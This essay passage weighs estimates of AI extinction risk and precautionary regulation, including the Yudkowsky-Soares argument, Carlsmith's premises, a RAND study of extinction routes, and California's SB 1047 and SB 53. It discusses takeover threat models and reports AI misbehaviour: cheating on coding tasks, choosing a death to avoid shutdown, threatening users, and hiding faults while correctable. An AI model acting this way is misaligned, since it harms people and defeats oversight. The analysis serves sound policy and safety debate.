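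Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters saw a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts saw an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

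This comparison makes the experts look slightly more accurate than they were because it includes only things that happened. Someone who gave a 25% chance to every proposed advance, including absurd ones, would do well on such a list. FRI also found no clear connection between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the short-term results give no reason to prefer 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse.

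But if a sceptic's confidence depends on AI developing slowly, she should be less confident if it develops much faster than she expected. Such rapid progress does little to weaken the view that people will keep control of AI however fast it improves.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs an ongoing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts have continued to underestimate AI. On a test of hard programming problems, they predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

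The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, they expected slower progress than the experts did. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public.

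Even FRI has had trouble reporting what its respondents meant. It once asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, as a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes. The expected share can be very different from the probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say "rapid", the chance of a majority saying so would be zero.

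### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should give extinction estimates no weight at all. They made the argument in 2024 and republished it more than two years later, with a new preface, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail for AI:

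- **Counting similar cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.
- **Calculating from a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move and have counted many of them. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the people who build it will behave.
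- **Trusting the forecaster's judgement.** A good record on elections doesn't show that someone is good at estimating the chance of extinction, and nobody can build up a record on events that almost never happen.

The tournament's own figures show how serious the problem with rare events is. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and experts gave it 97%, so humanity's survival would only slightly favour the superforecasters. An observer would have to watch about 112 similar worlds all survive before the evidence favoured the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

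Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would heavily burden some people, and it would owe them a better justification than a guess.

They are right that none of these numbers is a measurement. Nobody has shown that either side can estimate extinction risks as precisely as the figures 0.38% and 3% suggest. This makes very confident estimates particularly hard to defend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. If there is no good reference class, theory or track record, both need an exceptionally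 good argument. Someone who says the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 25% is making a much weaker claim.

### Can anyone avoid giving a number?

Some experts decline to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts for the chance of one by 2050, three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others said the risk was low, and others said too little was known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

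Grace replies in the FAQ that governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology relies on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be. She would prefer the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She accepts that the numbers are rough and thinks they are often a better reason to study the problem than to act on the exact figures.

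Grace is right about any government that decides by expected value. If such a government lets a technology proceed, its decision implies that the probability of danger is below some threshold, such as the 3.7% in the earlier example. Maximin and minimax regret don't require a probability, but both favoured the pause in that example.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security is probably an example. This is good advice when such policies are enough, but pausing AI development is different. A pause would be costly if the risk is negligible and might be essential if it is large, so a government that decides either way is making a judgment about the risk.

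The objection about missing evidence also counts against low probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Most people would agree that they shouldn't, even though nobody has a reference class for alien invasions either. People dismiss that threat because there is no sign of aliens on their way, whereas several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. This doesn't make an AI catastrophe likely, but people can't dismiss it for the same reason.

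Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy has a similar weakness. A company that builds a possibly dangerous system exposes everyone to risk based on its own belief that the system is safe enough, which reasonable people also reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments need a special justification for using force and companies don't. That is a serious reply, but it is a claim about who should bear the burden of proof, and the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't settle it.

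Another reason not to take comfort from a low estimate is that the forecaster may expect governments to prevent the disaster, as a reader of Hanania's article pointed out. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20% without regulation and 1% with it, and is 95% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is then about 2%. If governments decided not to regulate because of that estimate, they would raise the risk tenfold. AI Impacts' main question doesn't specify what governments will do. Researchers added the word "unimpeded" to a version they used at a public event at Harvard. This may help, but the audience was already so worried (its average estimate was about 50%) that nobody can tell how much difference the word made.

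### Cowen, Alexander and radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should stop trying to foresee where AI will lead. In a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted what printing would do to religion, science and politics, and he thought AI would be just as hard to predict. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many. He also suggested that people who speculate about the far future become gloomier the longer they talk, because destroying things is easier than creating them.

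He still thought the United States should go ahead with AI. He argued that Americans could not keep the world as it was, because rapid change was coming whatever they did, and that China might take the lead if they held back.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching Earth, nobody could say what the aliens would do, but it would be absurd to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

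Alexander is right that uncertainty about what AI will do is as much a reason to doubt a happy outcome as a terrible one. Many different futures could also end in extinction, so calling it one possibility among many doesn't show that it is unlikely. If humans lose control in 15 of 100 equally likely futures, the chance of losing control is 15%, even though each future has only a 1% chance.

But this doesn't show that the chance is high. Alexander also suggested that someone who is completely ignorant about whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. Like Greg Bognar's proposal to treat all outcomes as equally likely, this gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Complete ignorance therefore supports neither 50% nor a number close to zero, and defending either requires evidence about AI.

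Cowen's suggestion that talking about the future makes people gloomier is psychologically plausible, but FRI's eight-week discussion gives it little support. The worried participants became slightly less worried, and the sceptics hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because there were only 22 participants and most already had firm opinions.

His argument about China is stronger, and the charge of fallacy doesn't apply to it. If a pause can't work because other countries will build the same systems anyway, then a high probability of disaster is not a good reason to pause. But the claim that a pause can't work is a prediction about politics and technology over the next decade or two. A consistent agnostic should be unsure about that too, and want to know whether governments could agree to slow down together before deciding that they can't.

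A forecaster can reject agnosticism without claiming to know much. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves the remaining 25% for later dates, partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

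## The argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave much less room for being wrong, which makes them the obvious candidates if anyone who warns about AI is overconfident. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean the title literally. Both work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says he is talking about "the last human drawing the last breath" and considers this the most likely outcome.

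The claim is conditional, though. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Someone could accept this and still think extinction unlikely because she expects the research to stall or governments to ban it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a forecast of what will actually happen, so the two can't be compared directly.

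### The argument in four steps

1. **Training doesn't fix a system's goals.** Engineers don't write goals into an AI model. They use an automatic process called gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers score well. Many different goals could lead to the same good answers, so a high score doesn't reveal which of them the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Humans evolved under pressure to survive and have children, and it would have been hard to predict that they would end up loving ice cream.
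2. **Most goals conflict with human survival.** The AI needn't hate anyone. Soares argues that if a system can achieve its goal better by running more computers, and doesn't care about people, it will by default turn the world into something people can't live in.
3. **A far more capable system wins.** MIRI expects AI to pass human ability quickly and keep going. Its researchers point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.
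4. **The first failure is final.** Engineers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, their methods have to work the first time, because nobody will be around to fix them.

All four steps have to be right. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, someone would need to be almost 99% sure of each step, given the earlier ones, and would also have to allow for a flaw in the argument as a whole, as Ord and colleagues' formula requires.

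### Sure of the ending, unsure of the route

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without knowing how it will happen. Soares reasons similarly about superintelligence. He told Scripps News that he fears an AI that "does not need to take our nukes", because it could start from almost nothing and develop something better. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, seems to have had the same difficulty saying how disaster would happen. He wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

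This is a good answer to anyone who says they can't see how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Finding flaws in one extinction scenario refutes only that scenario.

But a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster for two reasons that don't apply to superintelligence. Grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners, and both sides start with the same pieces, so skill decides the game. The best player in the world would lose with only a king against a full set. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far intelligence can make up for a bad starting position.

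*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) argues that the main obstacle to overwhelming power is the quality of one's thinking, since anyone with an internet connection can get money and hire people to do physical work. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, is much more doubtful. He told Scripps News that a dangerous design would probably fail in the laboratory, as most drug designs do, and that existing laws control the necessary supplies well. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving".

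Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report Soares was criticising, took a position in between. He found stories of an AI takeover harder to tell without very advanced biological or molecular technology, especially if the AI couldn't also hack anything it liked. But he thought that methods nobody can think of yet might be the largest category.

Xing's objection seems strong against an AI that starts with only a server. It would be weaker if companies had already put AI systems in charge of factories, laboratories and power plants.

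### Does any evidence count against it?

The most detailed attack on the book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world. They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence from real AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, likewise says in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious ones.

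Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix, including models that cheated on programming tasks, a chatbot that became antisemitic, and models that chose to let someone die in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. They say they would expect this behavior if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and antisemitism are human faults that are rare in chatbots, so the list supports the opposite theory.

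A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that one superintelligent *human* with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That is surely right, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI being alien. Still, human-like motives would make near-certainty harder to defend, because very few humans want everyone dead.

The more serious complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. They regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, since companies trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues say one could argue the same way about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, who might be generous or might be planning to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we know much more about coworkers, from other people and from ourselves, than we do about AI models. But it points to an asymmetry in how Yudkowsky and Soares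 weigh behaviour. If misbehaviour is evidence for alien drives, good behaviour must be at least some evidence against them.

How strongly AI misbehaviour supports a theory depends on how often each competing theory predicts it. Suppose one theory implies misbehaviour in 1 conversation in 100 and a rival implies 1 in 10,000. Someone could count cases to find out which is closer. Unless Yudkowsky and Soares say how often alien drives should cause misbehaviour, each new scandal will seem to confirm their theory and millions of uneventful conversations won't count against it.

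Another reader defended them by saying that it is silly to demand evidence of dangerous behaviour now, because it may not appear until systems are very capable. Taleb and colleagues made a similar argument about GM crops, saying that evidence of ruin would arrive too late to use. This is a fair reply to people who won't act without proof, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be 95% sure, because the evidence is still missing even if there is a good reason for that.

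Parts of the argument can be tested today, and the evidence supports the first step fairly well: training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour that engineers want. In September 2026 OpenAI announced more cases of what it called misalignment, including an unreleased model that had told itself to "disregard its normal constraints". These cases provide little evidence about whether the behaviour that training does produce would be incompatible with human survival.

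### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little of what ends up in its brain. Gradient descent adjusts every part of the network that controls the model's behaviour, which makes it more like human learning. Children who grow up in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will predictably come to think so too. Their argument weakens the comparison but doesn't show that training is reliable, because people can learn a rule thoroughly and still look for ways round it when they could make money by doing so.

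Their best objection is to the fourth step. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues expect the same with AI, because there is a wide range of capability between a system that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to just switch off but couldn't wipe out humanity if it tried. AI systems should spend some time at that level, and people can learn from their failures then. This has already happened on a small scale, since the chatbots of 2025 followed instructions far better than the early ones.

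Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy about enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody knows how dragons would respond to training, because dragons don't exist.

The disagreement depends on whether early failures resemble the fatal one. Suppose there are five generations of AI before the first that could kill everyone, and each has an independent 50% chance of revealing the fault that would make that one deadly. Engineers would then have about a 97% chance of seeing the fault in time. But if the fault is that the system behaves well only while people can still correct it, all five generations may pass their tests without revealing it, and everyone would become more confident for no good reason. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to underrate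 the chance that slow progress gives people to save themselves, though people would have to notice the warning signs and act on them.

### Unstated assumptions and one-sided arguments

Many academic papers about AI and extinction rely on undefended assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers, which they found by searching two large databases in September 2024. Many authors describe AI as a rival to humans. A considerable number define dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, although nobody knows whether a machine could have either. Few discuss the infrastructure AI would need, or the companies and governments that would have to let the situation get out of control.

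This criticism is about a literature that doesn't include the book, since the search took place before the book came out and covered only journals and similar publications. Some of it also doesn't apply to the book's argument, which requires only an AI that plans well towards the wrong goal, not a conscious one. The point about infrastructure does apply. Anyone who thinks intelligence is the main obstacle to power is assuming that supplies, machinery and other people's resistance won't matter much, and Xing rejects that assumption.

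Other critics try to explain why people believe the argument. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz calls predictions "wishful" and suspects that some predictions about AI are partly marketing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in CityNews that doomsday stories help the leading companies recruit. Marketing could motivate a company that sells AI, but it is a poor explanation for the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't sell AI and want everyone to stop building it.

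Social pressure is a better candidate. Talking Points Memo describes a "very strange niche community" whose members identify themselves by their probability estimates, as an under-10% guy or a 50-plus guy. In such a community, an unusual estimate could easily become a sign of belonging.

People can also become nearly certain because they hear more of the arguments on one side, even if they resist pressure and judge each argument correctly. Suppose a woman starts with even odds of catastrophe, and each argument for it doubles the odds while each argument against it halves them. If she hears ten of each, she ends up back at even odds. If she spends her time among people who look for ways that AI could go wrong, she might hear ten arguments for catastrophe and three against, and put the odds at 128 to 1, which is more than 99%. If several of the ten are the same argument in different words,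 she has even less reason to be so sure.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which argues that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. The same bias can affect sceptics who mostly talk to other sceptics. Still, the bias gives people on either side good reason to distrust estimates very close to 0% or 100%, including their own.

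### How the framing changes the number

Carlsmith tried to make the reasoning explicit by splitting it into six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. His report, which he announced in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), considers AI systems that are better than people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans.

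Multiplying the probabilities of several premises tends to produce a low number. If each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

A shorter version in the report has three premises. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070. The second is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes than ones that do but still look attractive to use. The third is that the power-seeking systems, once in use, will disempower humanity. Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gave a combined probability of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% combined. Most of his remaining hope was that AI would arrive later than he expected, and he would have given humanity much better odds if it came after 2070.

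Soares thought that even 77% was too low, partly because he hadn't corrected for what he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". People commit it when they divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate-looking probability and trust the small product. For example, assigning 80% to each of the six premises gives 26%. If someone splits each premise in two and again assigns 80% to all twelve, the result falls to 7%, although nothing in the world has changed. To be consistent, they should assign about 89% to each, but few people like to give such high probabilities to a series of speculative claims.

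People also forget that each stage assumes that the earlier ones have happened. If companies have already released AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, then people have turned out to be bad at controlling AI, and the next failure is more likely. A chain of premises leaves out any catastrophe that skips one of them, such as the accidental release of a system that nobody wanted to use.

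The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks what it would take for a catastrophe to happen, while Lifland would rather ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so that survival is what needs explaining. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a model of this kind to Soares, in which any one of several failures is enough to cause disaster.

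Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, the three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might escape:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, and people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

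They compare the four escape routes to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. If each route is 90% likely to fail, the chance that all four fail is about 66%.

| What the person estimates | Invented estimate for each item | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six conditions for catastrophe, all needed | 80% likely to hold | 26% |
| Six conditions for survival, all needed | 80% likely to hold | 74% |
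| Four escape routes, one needed | 90% likely to fail | 66% |

The first and third rows have the same mathematical form, since a catastrophe requires every premise to be true in one and every escape route to fail in the other. They differ in the kind of claim that people are inclined to doubt. Someone who distrusts speculation will give low probabilities to stories about AI killing everyone if she is asked to judge them. If she is asked instead about a worldwide ban or a perfect monitoring system, she will give those low probabilities too, and so will come out as a pessimist.

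Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. As with GM crops, though, moving the burden of proof doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. They also claim that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. Someone who gives each escape route an even chance of working gets a 6% chance of catastrophe, and giving each about 68% lowers it to 1%. These figures aren't outlandish, but each has to be the chance that a route works given that the earlier ones have failed, and one event could ruin several routes together. For instance, a sudden leap in AI ability might leave no time for a ban and also defeat the monitoring.

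The comparison with Carlsmith is loose. He wrote about the period up to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a complete loss of human autonomy as failures to survive.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares on the forum LessWrong, sensibly concludes that people should argue about the individual probabilities instead of the shape of the model. Ten steps that are each 99% likely still have about a 90% chance of all happening. It would also help to do the calculation both ways. Someone who gets 26% from her premises and 66% from her escape routes has made a mistake, and shouldn't quote either number until she finds it.

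### One decision or many

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that escaping by one of the four routes would be enough. Vredenburgh borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A nuclear war is a decisive risk, because a few people could start one deliberately. A financial crisis is an accumulative risk, because the whole system gradually becomes so fragile that one shock can bring it down, without any single bank being the cause. If AI weakens many institutions in this way, humanity could be in danger even if scientific barriers prevented anyone from building a superintelligence.

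Vredenburgh also thinks the precautionary principle might not even permit a ban on powerful AI, let alone require one, because of the problem Thoma raised about risks that build up over time. Each new model may add too little risk to reach the threshold for precaution, and may bring large benefits in medicine or public services, even if the models' combined risk is serious. The principle leaves open whether to judge them singly or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to prefer the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

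If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, this difficulty disappears at the last step, because the decision to build a superintelligence would by itself far exceed any sensible threshold. But the difficulty would return if nobody could tell beforehand which model would be the last step.

Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees, but she objects to relying on an accident. She argues that a regulator who keeps the rules loose in the hope of an accident is using the victims as a means to protect everybody else. The accident would also have to be bad enough to frighten governments into a ban, but not so bad that it ended humanity. And an accumulative risk may give no such warning, since a fragile system can look healthy until it fails. For those risks, she would prefer something like central banks' stress tests.

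### What RAND tested

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon took the opposite approach to Soares in their 2025 study for RAND, and tried to describe in detail how AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

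They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive.
- **Disease.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
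- **Climate change.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if somebody secretly produced them in huge quantities.

In all three cases the AI would need to aim to cause human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer says none of this could happen by accident, but that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

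The hypothesis held in the sense that the team found no conclusive threat. But the word "conclusively" made the hypothesis easy to defend. Two of the three threats turned out to be very difficult to carry out but still possible, which is compatible with either a 0.1% or a 10% chance of extinction.

Soares would object that showing three routes are hard doesn't rule out a fourth, and that a superintelligence might find one that no team of three researchers would list. He would also reject the requirement that the AI must aim at extinction, since in his account people die as a side effect of some other project. But a project big enough to make the Earth uninhabitable would need an enormous amount of industry, and people would probably have time to see it coming. RAND's other requirements are harder to avoid, because an AI would need some control over physical systems whatever its method.

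Vermeer has since become more dismissive. In the Los Angeles Times in 2026, he complained that extinction forecasts are "prophecies" built on untestable assumptions. That is a fair description of the argument that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone. But anyone who takes comfort from the RAND study is assuming that a superintelligence would be limited to methods we already know about, which is just as hard to test.

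Vermeer also rejects the claim that the precautionary principle requires shutting down AI development. He writes in Scientific American that a shutdown would make sense only if people didn't care much about the benefits of AI, and they do. This is Gardiner's condition about gains, and Vermeer is probably right that AI doesn't meet it. But to conclude that the benefits are worth the risk, he still needs a rough idea of how big the risk is, and he says nobody has one.

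His own proposals avoid the problem, since they would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would make the routes his team studied harder to use. If Soares is right that an AI wouldn't need any of those routes, only the research would help.

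## Regulating AI before harm is proven

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to guard against AI disasters before any had happened. Legislative staff wrote that it would reduce the risk from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, quote the staff's phrase in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and argue that international law already obliges every state to deal with such risks.

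### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Such harm might come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or an AI system that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

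Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to work out whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

These duties were precautionary because they applied before anyone had been hurt. But the bill was milder than the Wingspread Statement, since "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law and no developer had to prove that its model was harmless. Developers had to look for dangers, but the state had to prove any carelessness in court.

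### Why Newsom vetoed it

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, said that people have a history of waiting for technology to do harm "and then wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give people a "false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. And he wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

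The objection about size is a reason for a broader bill, though that would have burdened many more developers. The objection about use is good if the danger comes from, say, a hospital relying on a bad model. It is much weaker if the danger is that someone steals a model or that the model acts on its own, because the developer's intended use doesn't matter in those cases.

The weak precautionary principle lets a government reject a precaution because it is too expensive but not because the science is uncertain, so only the demand for evidence conflicts with it. The California Chamber of Commerce did not violate the principle when it welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

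### What California passed instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | Precaution |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No | Precaution |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Precaution |
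| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes, for the largest companies | Depends on the plan |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No | Information |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Information |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Information |

The duty to follow a published plan can work as a precaution. If a company promises to withhold any model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, SB 53 obliges it to keep that promise. But the company doesn't have to make the promise, and it can change its plan as long as it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies that have to publish a plan. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power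 used to train the model, which would have been at least $10 million.

Much the same happened in New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final version, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. In both states, legislators approved a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but the final law mostly requires disclosure.

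### The demand for evidence first

Others also wanted more evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep to existing rules until people understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of the computer systems we already have. Asking about marginal risk is sensible, because restricting a chatbot won't prevent much harm if it gives out only instructions that anyone can find in a library.

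Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after nine successful flights.

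They also think that calls for evidence have often been a way to delay. They compare three statements worded so similarly that it is hard to tell which danger each is about. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained that SB 1047 put too much emphasis on "hypothetical risks".

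The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could have said the same things, correctly, about a danger that turned out not to exist. The tobacco industry was also denying plenty of existing evidence in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The comparison works better as an argument for disclosure, because AI companies, like tobacco companies, know things about their products that outsiders can't check. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high standard of evidence had ties to companies that their article did not disclose. Those ties don't refute the article, but it should have disclosed them.

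In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering large models, assessing their risks independently and reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully met one of these goals by February 2025, by setting up a government institute for AI safety.

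Companies may not produce this evidence unless they are told to. Lawyers warn businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, because the other side can use the documents in court. Investigating a risk can therefore leave a company worse off than not investigating it.

The distinction also helps answer Newsom's complaint about size. A crude threshold is good enough for registration, because a company covered by mistake just does some unnecessary paperwork. It may not be good enough for a ban on release, since people lose a useful product if the ban covers the wrong model.

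But disclosure alone doesn't prevent harm. If a company reported that its new model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have complied with a pure disclosure law, and someone would still have to decide whether to allow the release. Bommasani and his colleagues also favour a registry, incident reports and monitoring, although they don't say what part regulators should play. The two sides mostly disagree about what a government may do before harm is proven.

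### The evidence dilemma

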